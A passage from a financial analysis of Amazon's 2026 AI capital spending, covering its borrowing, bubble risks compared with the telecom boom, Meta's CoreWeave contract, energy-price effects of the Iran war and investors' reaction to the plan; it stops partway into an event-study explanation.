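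Amazon expects capex to rise in 2027, and it would need more capacity to meet its growth forecast for 2028. Positive free cash flow before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless cash from operations grows even faster than it has this year. Amazon could make free cash flow positive sooner by cutting its spending, but it would then have less new capacity to sell a year or two later.

### Borrowing to fill the gap

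Jassy reportedly told analysts in October that Amazon can afford the plan. Amazon had $123 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, enough to cover the latest shortfall for almost three years, but it has chosen to borrow heavily.

Amazon started 2026 with $68.0 billion of bonds outstanding, including $15.0 billion issued in November 2025, according to *Debt*, a note in its annual report. In March it raised nearly $54 billion in dollars and euros. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) calls this the largest corporate bond financing ever and says it attracted a record volume of orders. Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026) reports that Amazon sold C$14 billion of bonds (about US$10 billion) in June, a record for a Canadian dollar bond sale.

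Amazon had to offer better terms in July, when it borrowed another $25 billion. *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon paid an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on its longest bonds, and that orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March. *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts July's orders at 1.6 times. Both can be right, because orders peaked at about $62 billion and fell to $41 billion after the banks reduced the yield.

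The July sale brought Amazon's borrowing for the year to $92 billion. Amazon told the banks that it didn't plan to issue more debt in 2026, Stanciuc reported, but in September it sold its first bonds in sterling. It raised £4.25 billion, or about $5.8 billion, at yields from around 5.2 percent on three-year bonds to 6.7 percent on 19-year bonds, according to Euronext. Amazon may have changed its plans because it had raised its capital spending estimate to $220 billion in the meantime.

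By the end of September, Amazon had borrowed about $98 billion in 2026. Its negative free cash flow accounts for about $58 billion of that, and its purchases of OpenAI and Anthropic stock for another $25 billion.

On 1 December Amazon priced a further $13 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for Amazon shares under certain conditions. The bonds pay 0.75 percent interest and fall due in January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. The conversion price is about $341 a share, 30 percent above the market price that day. Investors accept the low interest because they will gain if the shares rise far enough.

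The convertible bonds cost Amazon more than their interest rate. It is spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the dilution of existing shareholders. Spread over the life of the bonds, that adds roughly 3.4 percent a year to their cost. Amazon may use the rest of the money for capital spending, acquisitions or repaying other debt, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026).

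All this borrowing would bring Amazon's bonds to about $179 billion, before subtracting any repayments during the year. That is more than two and a half times the amount at the end of 2025, but only slightly more than Amazon's operations generate in a year. At an illustrative rate of 5 percent, interest on the $98 billion it borrowed through September would be about $5 billion a year. Amazon earned $28.1 billion in operating income in the third quarter alone, so it can easily pay that interest.

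Besides its bonds, Amazon had $96.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, another note in the annual report. The note doesn't include a separate figure for data centers. Amazon will owe the rent even if demand falls, and reducing these payments would be harder than canceling next year's chip orders.

The interest rate also sets a minimum for the return on the new capacity. The investment in the worked example earns 8 percent, which leaves little profit if the company borrows at 6 percent. If the chips lasted four years instead of five, there would be none. Some of the bonds Amazon sold in July don't fall due until 2066. Long-term debt suits buildings that may last decades, but Amazon will have replaced this year's chips several times before it has to repay those bonds.

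## Whether the spending is a bubble, and what Meta's CoreWeave deal shows

Jassy's fifth premise is that there is no bubble, "at least for Amazon". People who call the AI boom a bubble may mean that it relies on heavy borrowing, that shares are overpriced, or that companies are building data centers nobody needs. Jassy could be right in one of these senses and wrong in another.

### Three meanings of "bubble"

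In a share-price bubble, investors pay more for companies than their future profits will justify. Suppose the market values a company at $1 trillion, the company pays no dividends, and its investors want to earn 8 percent a year. The company must then be worth about $2.2 trillion in ten years. If investors at that point pay 20 times yearly profit for it, it must earn about $108 billion a year. The evidence for such a bubble is a large gap between the profit needed to justify the share price and any profit the company could plausibly earn. A fall in the price doesn't prove much by itself, because shares also fall when interest rates rise.

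In an overcapacity bubble, companies build more than customers will use at prices that cover the cost. Signs would include idle data centers, rents falling faster than the cost of computing, and customers asking to get out of their contracts. There is little sign of this in 2026. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply, but that analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns. Some of the demand it describes is "captive", meaning that the cloud companies use the capacity for their own products, so a data center can be full without any outside customer having agreed to pay for it.

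The third meaning concerns debt. Borrowing becomes dangerous when companies can repay only if they keep growing quickly. A company in this position can fail even when its data centers are full. The warning signs are interest payments larger than operating income and lenders who demand much higher yields.

Share prices can also collapse without the company failing. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has roughly tripled its yearly revenue since 2000, but its shares only regained their 2000 peak in December 2025. An investor who bought at that peak, correctly expecting the internet to need far more of Cisco's equipment, would have waited 25 years for the share price to recover.

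Jassy is mainly denying that Amazon will have too much capacity. His evidence in the letter Amazon published is unserved demand and customer commitments, which have little to do with whether Amazon's shares are overpriced. The letter's AI section also doesn't discuss debt.

His qualifier is more convincing for debt than for capacity. Amazon's ability to repay its bonds depends mostly on its own large profits. But AWS competes with Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies to sell computing, so if they build too much and cut their prices, AWS will have to match them, even if its own plans were sensible.

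### The telecom boom around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for the internet. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, claimed it was doubling every 100 days. Over two years, the claimed rate would have multiplied traffic by almost 160, while the actual rate multiplied it by about four.

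Supply also grew faster than the builders expected. Engineers learned to send many signals through one fiber using different colors of light, so the same cable could carry far more traffic. Prices collapsed and most of the new fiber sat unused. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud had made its finances look much better than they were.

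Demand from online video and cloud computing eventually filled much of the fiber, but by then many of the companies that had laid it had failed. A Singaporean company had bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million. The new owners had paid so little for the network that they could earn a good return at prices that would have ruined the original investors.

Amazon is also building years ahead of revenue, at the same time as its competitors, and is relying on a forecast of very fast growth. If AWS grew by 20 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 instead of the more than 40 percent Jassy expects, its 2028 sales would be about $252 billion instead of about $344 billion. AWS would still be growing faster than most large companies, but it could have about 37 percent more capacity than it needed unless it slowed construction in time.

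AI computing could also become more plentiful without new data centers, as fiber capacity did. Meta told investors in October that it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the whole gain came from using less computing, Meta would need a tenth as much for the same work, and people would have to use Muse ten times as much to keep the same chips busy. So far, cheaper AI has brought more than enough extra use, but telecom companies also expected demand to absorb whatever they built.

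Amazon is in a stronger position than the failed telecom companies for two reasons. Customers are already using its new capacity, whereas much of the telecom companies' fiber was unused from the day it was laid. Amazon also has a large, profitable business that can pay its interest, so it would probably survive if AI demand came five years late. Global Crossing depended on income from its new network to repay its debts.

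Amazon's chips would not be worth much by then, though, and in this respect its position is worse than the fiber companies' was. Fiber lasts for decades, so cable laid in 1999 could carry video in 2010. Fitzgerald reports that about 65 percent of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment with useful lives of about six years. If Amazon's mix is similar, most of what it spends on AI has to pay for itself by the early 2030s. The land, buildings and power connections are more like fiber, because they could still serve demand that came late.

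### Why a company might overbuild on purpose

Jassy also has a reason to build a lot even if he isn't sure of the demand. He calls AI a "land rush" and says Amazon is investing to be the "meaningful leader". Companies tend to stay with the cloud provider that holds their data, and prefer to run AI close to that data. If AWS turned away a customer in 2026, it could lose that customer's ordinary cloud business too, for many years.

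Fitzgerald quotes Jassy telling analysts on a call in October that spreading the spending over 25 years might be "more convenient," but that the opportunity was not arriving that slowly.

An invented example shows when this argument works. A cloud company can build either $100 billion or $150 billion of capacity. Customers will want all $150 billion if demand is strong, but only $100 billion if it is weak. Capacity in use earns a total profit of 20 percent of its cost. If the company builds too much, the extra $50 billion of capacity sits idle for a few years, and the company loses $15 billion before recovering the rest. If it builds too little, the customers it turns away never come back, and it loses $40 billion of future profit.

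| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Build $100 billion | –$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Build $150 billion | +$30 billion | +$5 billion |

Building too much costs the company $15 billion compared with the best choice, and building too little costs it $50 billion. If p is the chance of strong demand, the small plan earns an average of 20 − 40p, in billions of dollars, and the large plan earns 5 + 25p. The large plan is better whenever p is above 23 percent, so above that level the company should build the extra capacity even if it thinks it probably won't need it.

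The result depends heavily on whether customers really leave for good and whether the surplus keeps its value. This table gives the chance of strong demand at which the large plan becomes the better choice:

| | Surplus costs $15 billion | Surplus is a total loss of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for good | 23% | 50% |
| Customers come back | 60% | 83% |

Jassy's argument is strongest for spending on buildings and power, which keep their value, and on capacity for ordinary companies, which find it hard to move their data. It is much weaker for AI chips that AWS buys for AI laboratories. The chips lose value quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI already buy computing from several suppliers, so a laboratory that AWS turned away this year could easily return next year. AWS could reduce its risk by building data centers early and ordering chips as late as it can.

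The example also leaves out the other companies building capacity. Suppose four companies face the same choice, and the market turns out to need $450 billion of capacity. If each builds $100 billion, there is a shortage, and any company that built more would take customers from the rest. So each builds $150 billion, and a quarter of the $600 billion total is idle, even though no company made an obvious mistake.

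Prices would then fall for full data centers as well as idle ones, because a company that has already paid for a data center gains by renting it out at any price above the running cost. Amazon would lose much more than the $15 billion in the example, and its share of the market would be worth less.

Shortages of chips, memory and power currently limit how much any company can overbuild. They hold back all the companies at once, and no company would choose to hold back alone. But the shortages will ease as suppliers expand, and the companies have already made plans for when that happens.

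### What the four largest builders plan to spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's figures from the end of October.

| Company | Plan early in 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
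| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the four-company total, although some of its spending goes to warehouses and satellites.

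These plans have grown partly because equipment costs more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said higher component prices, particularly for memory, were the main reason Meta raised its plan in April, and Amazon gave the same reason in July. To the extent that prices explain the increases, the companies are not building more than they planned in January, so the increases add less to the risk of overcapacity than they seem to. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because demand was weak.

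The spending is using up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $62.4 billion, 70 percent lower than a year earlier, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

Capex leaves out much of what the companies have promised to pay later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases that had not begun and similar obligations. Meta had $279 billion of future data center leases in July, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. A company that has built too much can cut its next capex budget but can't easily cancel these contracts, so the industry is more likely to keep adding capacity for some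 time after demand slows.

### Why Meta rents from CoreWeave

On 9 April, the day Jassy's letter came out, Meta agreed to buy about $21 billion of AI computing through December 2032 from CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave (2026) said it would supply Meta from several locations and that the capacity would include some of the first installations of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

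Meta's new $21 billion contract with CoreWeave adds to a $14.2 billion contract from September 2025, for a total of about $35 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) says this makes Meta one of CoreWeave's largest customers. The new capacity is for inference and becomes available from 2027, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). Spread over six years, the new contract comes to about $3.5 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of Meta's own planned capital spending for 2026.

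Meta rents from CoreWeave mainly to add capacity sooner, even though it is building on this scale itself and CoreWeave has to charge enough to cover its own profit and expensive loans. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company was signing cloud deals that would start in 2026 and 2027, "allowing us to scale more quickly." These deals and Meta's infrastructure purchases added $107 billion to its commitments in the first quarter. Li also admitted on the call that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026).

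Renting also means that CoreWeave pays for the chips upfront. Meta doesn't gain much flexibility, because a six-year contract lasts about as long as the chips do, but Meta can leave in 2033 without owning an old data center. Meta is also spreading its orders among suppliers. In March it signed a similar deal, worth $27 billion, with Nebius, another neocloud.

The deal is good evidence for Jassy's claim that computing is scarce. Meta had $81.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and could have built the capacity itself if it had been willing to wait, but it chose to pay extra for speed. Meta's money also comes mainly from advertising, not from investors in AI start-ups, so the deal avoids circular financing. The deal also supports the land-rush argument, since any cloud company that wanted this business and lacked the capacity has lost it until the end of 2032.

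However, Meta has yet to show that people will pay enough for what it runs on these chips. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors in October that Muse should become profitable once it is more efficient and its revenue has grown. Until then, Meta is paying for Muse mostly with its advertising profits. Its orders show that it wants computing, but profitable AI sales would be stronger evidence against a bubble.

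### Few buyers and borrowed money

The deal looks more worrying from CoreWeave's side. Microsoft provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. After the Meta deal, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that no customer would account for more than 35 percent of sales, according to The Next Web. CoreWeave still depends on a handful of companies, though, and the largest are building their own data centers. If Meta or Microsoft ends up with too much capacity, it can stop renting from CoreWeave long before it closes any of its own data centers.

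On the same day as the Meta deal, CoreWeave announced plans to borrow $4.25 billion. It would raise $3 billion through convertible notes paying 1.5 to 2 percent, and $1.25 billion through unsecured bonds at about 10 percent. Unsecured bonds give lenders no claim on particular assets, and their rate was typical of junk bonds, which carry a high risk of default. CoreWeave already owed about $30 billion. A contract financed at 10 percent has to be very profitable to leave anything for shareholders, even when the customer is as rich as Meta.

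By October lenders wanted much higher returns from CoreWeave. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The price of insuring its debt implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, about twice as high as a year earlier. Such figures usually overstate the real chance, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk. Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that investors saw CoreWeave as something of an early warning sign for AI investments.

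CoreWeave's backlog rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, and its third-quarter revenue was 168 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). But its interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. CoreWeave is the clearest case so far of a company struggling with its debt while demand for its product is booming, so full data centers don't prove that the companies running them are financially safe.

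In November CoreWeave said it would not sell more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and planned a loan tied to customer contracts at 7 to 7.5 percent, about half the yield on its junk bonds. The difference suggests lenders trust customers' promises to pay CoreWeave much more than they trust CoreWeave. Contracts like Meta's can keep CoreWeave in business, as long as it finishes the data centers on time and the customers remain financially strong.

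Amazon is in much less danger of bankruptcy than CoreWeave, since its debt is low and its profits cover its interest many times over, but falling prices could still hurt it. If CoreWeave failed while computing was scarce, AWS might gain some of its customers. But if it failed during a surplus, its creditors could sell the chips cheaply to a new owner, who could then undercut AWS, as the buyers of bankrupt fiber networks undercut their competitors.

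### What central banks and economists think

In an assessment published on 26 November, the Bank of England found that AI investment was supporting global growth, but that the amount and variety of borrowing behind it were making the financial system more vulnerable, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

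That is about two-fifths of the capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, though the Bank may be counting more companies. The largest builders therefore still pay for most of their data centers with their own cash, which very few telecom companies could do in 2000. *Not everybody always wins* (Dina, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Bank had earlier put all AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion. This larger figure presumably includes weaker borrowers such as the neoclouds.

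The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy do better than expected, but that it could threaten financial stability if markets were overvaluing the returns or if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The telecom companies were ruined because their profits arrived late. Even if AI proves useful, a short delay in profits can bankrupt a company with debts to repay.

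Bailey and the Bank are mostly warning about share prices and debt across the financial system, while Jassy is making a claim about one company's data centers, so they could all be right. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, connects the two. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money, and that a downturn among technology companies could spread through the economy. Those other businesses include the companies that Jassy expects to provide most of the demand for AI in the long run. If they have to pay more to borrow, or cut their budgets in a recession, they will probably take longer to rebuild their software around AI, and AWS will wait longer for the customers it is building for.

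## What the Iran war and energy prices changed

The Iran war could have caused that kind of downturn in 2026. It began on 28 February, about three weeks after Amazon announced its $200 billion plan, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, and soon hardly any tankers got through. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the strait.

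Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, closed at $72.48 a barrel on the last trading day before the war and passed $100 on 8 March. On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, and Brent fell 13 percent in a day. It closed at $95.92 on 9 April, the day of Jassy's letter, still 32 percent above its prewar price. American gasoline had risen from $2.98 a gallon to $4.16.

### The letter and the damaged data centers

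In the letter Amazon published that day, Jassy doesn't mention Iran, the strait or energy prices. The closest he comes is including "geopolitical and military conflict" in a list of major changes under way, after AI, robotics and the space industry. Semafor reported that he had dismissed concerns about the spending, and it cited the energy shocks from the Middle East as context, but he did not address energy.

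Jassy's letter also leaves out the damage to AWS's data centers, and mentions the United Arab Emirates only as a place where Amazon tried out 20-minute deliveries. In early March, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, as Chan reported in *Iran’s revenge* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage in some places. AWS told customers to move their work out of the region and expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

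The strikes exposed a weakness in how AWS protects its customers, although the disruption stayed local and damage to three buildings matters little to a $200 billion plan. AWS divides each of its 39 regions into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other. That is far enough apart to keep a fire or a power cut from affecting them all, but a war can disable several at once. Customers then need capacity in another region, and AWS had little to spare in 2026.

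### Melissa Otto's warning

Before the war, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had planned to spend about $635 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. In Swift's Reuters article of 31 March, *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test*, Melissa Otto warned that lasting high oil prices from the war could force the companies to revise those plans within months. Otto is head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' forecasts. She thought a cut could set off a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets", because hopes for AI had driven share prices to record highs.

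None of the companies had signaled a cut. Otto's own note a day earlier, *CERAWeek 2026* (2026), described a milder possibility, in which they would push some of the spending into 2027 and 2028. AWS could do that quite easily with servers, which it usually buys only a few months before it needs them, but postponing a half-finished building would be harder. Jassy told analysts in July that "if the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," according to a transcript from VectorShift.

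The second half of Otto's warning is easy to believe, since the profits of chipmakers and many other companies depend on this spending. The first half is less certain because it depends on how costlier oil and gas would affect data center budgets.

### Electricity bills

Higher energy prices would most obviously affect Amazon through its power bill. A gigawatt of computing running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours). At an illustrative price of $70 a megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $613 million. A 50 percent price rise would add about $307 million a year.

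S&P Global estimates that a data center built for inference costs $25 billion to $30 billion in capital per gigawatt, so one year of the higher electricity price would add 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The estimate dates from September 2025, before the latest jump in component prices, and excludes application-specific chips such as Trainium, which tend to cost more upfront than general-purpose GPUs. Amazon's net capex in 2025 was about $33 billion for each gigawatt AWS added, although that includes spending on warehouses and on data centers that will open later. If capital costs exceed S&P Global's range, the extra electricity would add an even smaller percentage.

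But one percent understates the problem if the price stays high. Over 15 years, the extra $307 million a year would add up to $4.6 billion, or 15 to 18 percent of the capital cost. Yearly revenue is also a fairer comparison for a yearly bill. At the earlier estimate of $7 billion per gigawatt, the increase would take 4.4 percent of sales. If AWS couldn't pass it on to customers, an operating margin of 39 percent would fall to about 35 percent.

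AWS would notice that, but it would be very unlikely to stop building, because it would be giving up $7 billion in yearly sales to avoid a $920 million power bill. If power started at $100 a megawatt-hour, a 50 percent rise would bring the bill to about $1.3 billion, which wouldn't change the decision.

The war probably raised AWS's power costs by much less than 50 percent. American power stations burn very little oil, and most of their gas comes from American wells. Data centers in Europe and Asia are more exposed because those regions import LNG. Amazon has also signed contracts to secure electricity for existing and future operations. In the second quarter it recorded a gain of about $600 million on some of them, nearly the cost of a year's power for the gigawatt in the example. Olsavsky didn't explain the gain, but contracts to buy electricity become more valuable when the expected market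 price rises.

The gain is unrealized and could reverse. Most of it went to AWS, and without it AWS's operating margin for that quarter would have been about 38 percent instead of 39.

At CERAWeek, the energy conference in Houston that Otto attended in March, speakers repeatedly complained that the United States had invested too little in energy infrastructure. Amazon and Alphabet plan to support work on the grid. A power shortage threatens the 2026 plan more than high electricity prices do, because a data center that can't connect to the grid earns nothing, whatever electricity costs.

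### Chips, memory and construction

The war could also make chips scarcer. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during manufacturing, and Qatar, one of the largest producers, ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Otto writes that the blockages had already affected helium supplies for factories in Asia, which make many of the chips and components that data centers need. Those factories also rely on energy shipped through the strait.

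The cost of chips rose by about 50 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI capex cycle*, a March study by the German insurer Allianz. But the war began two-thirds of the way through the quarter, so it can't explain most of the increase. VectorShift's summary of Amazon's first-quarter call attributes the soaring cost of memory and storage to an imbalance between supply and demand. AI companies' orders presumably account for much of that imbalance, and memory would have been expensive in 2026 even without the war.

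Higher component prices, whatever their cause, affect Amazon far more than higher electricity prices do. A 50 percent rise in power prices would cost about $1.2 billion a year across all 3.9 GW of power capacity that AWS added in 2025, while higher memory prices have added $20 billion to the 2026 plan.

Higher prices also reduce the return on each server. Jassy said in July that servers and networking equipment take, on average, a little less than three years to pay for themselves. Suppose that $100 of equipment brings in $35 a year for five years, which fits that description:

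| Price of the equipment | Time to recover the cost | Profit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2.9 years | $75 |
| $110 | 3.1 years | $65 |
| $150 | 4.3 years | $25 |

If equipment costs 50 percent more and income stays the same, two-thirds of the profit disappears. AWS can probably charge new customers more while computing is scarce, but it can't raise prices it has already agreed to.

The war also raised construction costs by disrupting the supply of aluminum and making fuel for trucks and machinery more expensive. If buildings and power equipment made up a hypothetical $10 billion of the capital cost of a gigawatt of capacity, a 10 percent increase would add $1 billion. Opening that gigawatt six months late because materials hadn't arrived would be worse, since it would postpone about $3.5 billion of revenue.

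### Customers' budgets and interest rates

Otto's main concern was economic growth. If energy prices jump by 30 percent, she told Reuters, "that's going to hurt consumers, that's going to hurt companies." Those companies include AWS's customers, who may put off moving their software to the cloud if their fuel bills rise. If AWS grew by 35 percent in 2027 instead of 40, it would lose almost $9 billion of sales that year, several times the extra cost of electricity in the example, and it would already have paid for most of the capacity.

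The war hurt Amazon's stores more directly. Olsavsky said in July that fuel inflation from the conflict and a shortage of drivers had raised transportation costs. Amazon recovered part of the increase through a fuel surcharge, introduced in April, on merchants whose goods it stores and ships. The stores' profits help pay for the data centers, so Amazon would have to borrow more if fuel prices stayed high for long.

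Borrowing could become more expensive. Costly energy pushes up inflation, and central banks usually respond by raising interest rates. Otto reported that in March, S&P Global Market Intelligence expected two rate increases in the second half of 2026. According to Axios' *How the AI transition is jolting Big Tech stocks*, Mike Treacy, a risk manager at the clearinghouse Apex, said technology companies' shares had become more sensitive to interest rates because the companies now borrow to pay for AI.

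Amazon can afford higher interest rates, since each extra percentage point on what it borrowed through September costs only about $1 billion a year. But CoreWeave already earns too little to cover its interest, and OpenAI still needs money from investors, who are harder to persuade when safe bonds pay more. Higher rates would therefore hurt AWS mostly through its customers. Higher rates, slower growth and expensive components could together do more damage to Amazon's plan than its electricity bill.

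### Why Allianz called AI spending "war-proof for now"

Allianz finds that technology is among the capital-intensive American industries whose investment normally falls most after severe swings in energy prices, with a correlation of about −30 percent. Oil companies may also invest less after such swings, but they earn more when prices rise.

It still expected the AI boom to continue, for three main reasons. The largest cloud companies dominated their markets and had large cash reserves, so they could keep building through a bad year. Governments were adding demand because they wanted computing in their own countries, and Allianz expected worldwide data center capacity to double to about 200 GW by 2030. Semiconductor suppliers also gave AI orders priority. If a shortage of LNG or helium slowed factories in South Korea and Taiwan, phone and car makers would presumably run short before AWS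 did.

Allianz said "for now" because it had several reservations. It warned that a further 50 percent rise in chip costs could delay projects and persuade more companies to lease equipment instead of buying it, which it thought could save them 20 to 30 percent. It also noted that lenders were demanding higher yields from riskier borrowers, a sign that investors had begun to worry about balance sheets. It expected volatile energy prices to change what companies spent money on more than how much they spent.

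Otto and Allianz disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Otto was describing what might happen if energy prices stayed high, and Allianz was describing what companies could withstand in the near term. They mostly disagree about whether the builders would cut investment in a weaker economy, as ordinary companies do. Allianz had the better argument in March, because companies with plenty of cash and customers waiting for capacity have little reason to cut. But the builders' free cash flow has shrunk since then, so they would be much more dependent on lenders in another energy shock.

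### What happened after the letter

Oil became more expensive again after the letter. Brent reached a four-year high of $126 on 30 April, as the United States blockaded Iranian ports and Iran kept restricting traffic through the strait. The two countries signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, and a week later Brent closed at $73.74, close to its price before the war. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and attacks on ships continued into October. But by the middle of that month, the Middle East's oil exports were back above their earlier level, partly because exporters had found other routes.

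The four companies didn't cut their spending. By October they planned to spend 13 to 17 percent more than the $635 billion that Otto thought they might have to revise. AWS's accelerating sales suggest that customers' budgets held up too, but sales are slow to reflect weaker demand during a shortage. If some companies had postponed their projects, AWS could have rented the space to others on the waiting list, and its revenue wouldn't have changed.

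Allianz's forecast was therefore right for 2026, but oil prices didn't stay high long enough to test it fully. Brent was back near its prewar price within four months. A year of oil above $100 might have had the effect Otto feared.

### Higher prices or more capacity

Jassy said the $20 billion that Amazon added to its plan in July reflected only the cost of memory and wasn't an expansion, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Revenues Jump 20 Percent to $200.6 Billion*.

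AWS's construction target supports that explanation. Jassy's goal of doubling power capacity by the end of 2027 was the same in July as in April, although he had $20 billion more to spend. But AWS could also be spending the extra money on more or better chips for buildings with the same power supply. If the explanation is right, Amazon's spending will grow by 71 percent in 2026, while the amount it buys will grow by no more than about 56 percent. The real increase may be even smaller, since the February plan probably allowed for some of the price rises already under way.

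This explanation covers only the first $20 billion of the increase. If Amazon keeps spending at its third-quarter pace and finishes the year near $250 billion, another $30 billion will remain unexplained. Memory may have become even more expensive, or AWS may be building faster than it planned.

The war probably accounts for little of the $20 billion. In his prepared remarks in July, Olsavsky linked the conflict to delivery fuel costs, not to memory. Peace in the Gulf would therefore do little to reduce Amazon's capital spending. Memory prices will fall when manufacturers produce more or AI companies order less, though a collapse in those orders would be a much bigger problem for Amazon than expensive memory.

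## How investors and analysts reacted

By the time Jassy published his letter, many investors had already responded to the $200 billion plan by selling Amazon's shares.

### The fall in February

Amazon announced the plan on 5 February, after the market closed. The shares fell about 11 percent in after-hours trading, to around $199, CRN reported. They recovered about half of that loss the next day and closed at $210.32, down 5.55 percent, according to *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026). Bloomberg called it their biggest one-day fall in six months. Trading volume was about four times the daily average.

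The Nasdaq composite, an index weighted toward technology companies, rose about 2.2 percent on the day Amazon's shares fell, so Amazon did 7.7 percentage points worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street Shook by Amazon Earnings Miss and $200 Billion AI Spending* (2026) put the company's market value at $2.38 trillion, and 7.7 percent of that is more than $180 billion.

Yet the plan exceeded analysts' forecasts by only $40 billion to $50 billion. Even if investors expected Amazon to waste all the extra money, that would explain less than a third of the loss. They may have feared that Amazon would keep spending at this rate for years. Amazon also gave a weak profit forecast, saying its first-quarter operating income could be as low as $16.5 billion, compared with $18.4 billion a year earlier.

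Jassy told analysts that the plan was no "quixotic top-line grab" and that AWS had years of experience in forecasting demand without ending up with "a lot of wasted capacity". Most analysts found his appeal to AWS's record more persuasive than investors did. Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Amazon (AMZN)* collected notes from ten firms. All ten lowered their price targets (the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year), but nine still recommended the shares. Those nine cut their targets by an average of 9 percent, from about $308 to $279.

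UBS, the most optimistic, thought the spending implied that AWS's growth could reach 38 percent in 2026 and that its backlog could approach $400 billion. AWS is now on course to grow by about 36 percent for the year, and its backlog had passed $400 billion by the end of June. Citi expected free cash flow to recover in 2027, which looks doubtful now that Amazon plans to raise capital spending again that year. Evercore kept its recommendation but expected the shares to show no clear direction until growth was obviously faster or a recovery in cash flow looked near.

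D.A. Davidson withdrew its buy rating and cut its target from $300 to $175. It argued that AWS was losing its lead to Microsoft and Google and was "scrambling to catch up through escalating investment". AWS's growth has sped up sharply since then, but both rivals are still growing faster. The firm also feared that Amazon's stores would suffer as people began shopping through chatbots. Amazon evidently sees some danger there too. In September it blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its online store, Herrera reported. An assistant that shops for someone bypasses the advertisements that earn Amazon much of its profit.

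### How much the letter moved the shares

On 9 April Amazon's shares closed at $233.65, up $12.40 or 5.6 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Parameter, a financial news site, reported that this was their largest daily gain since 31 October 2025.

The letter can't take credit for all of it, because most of the market rose that day. Economists separate the two with an event study, which subtracts the change they would have expected without the news:

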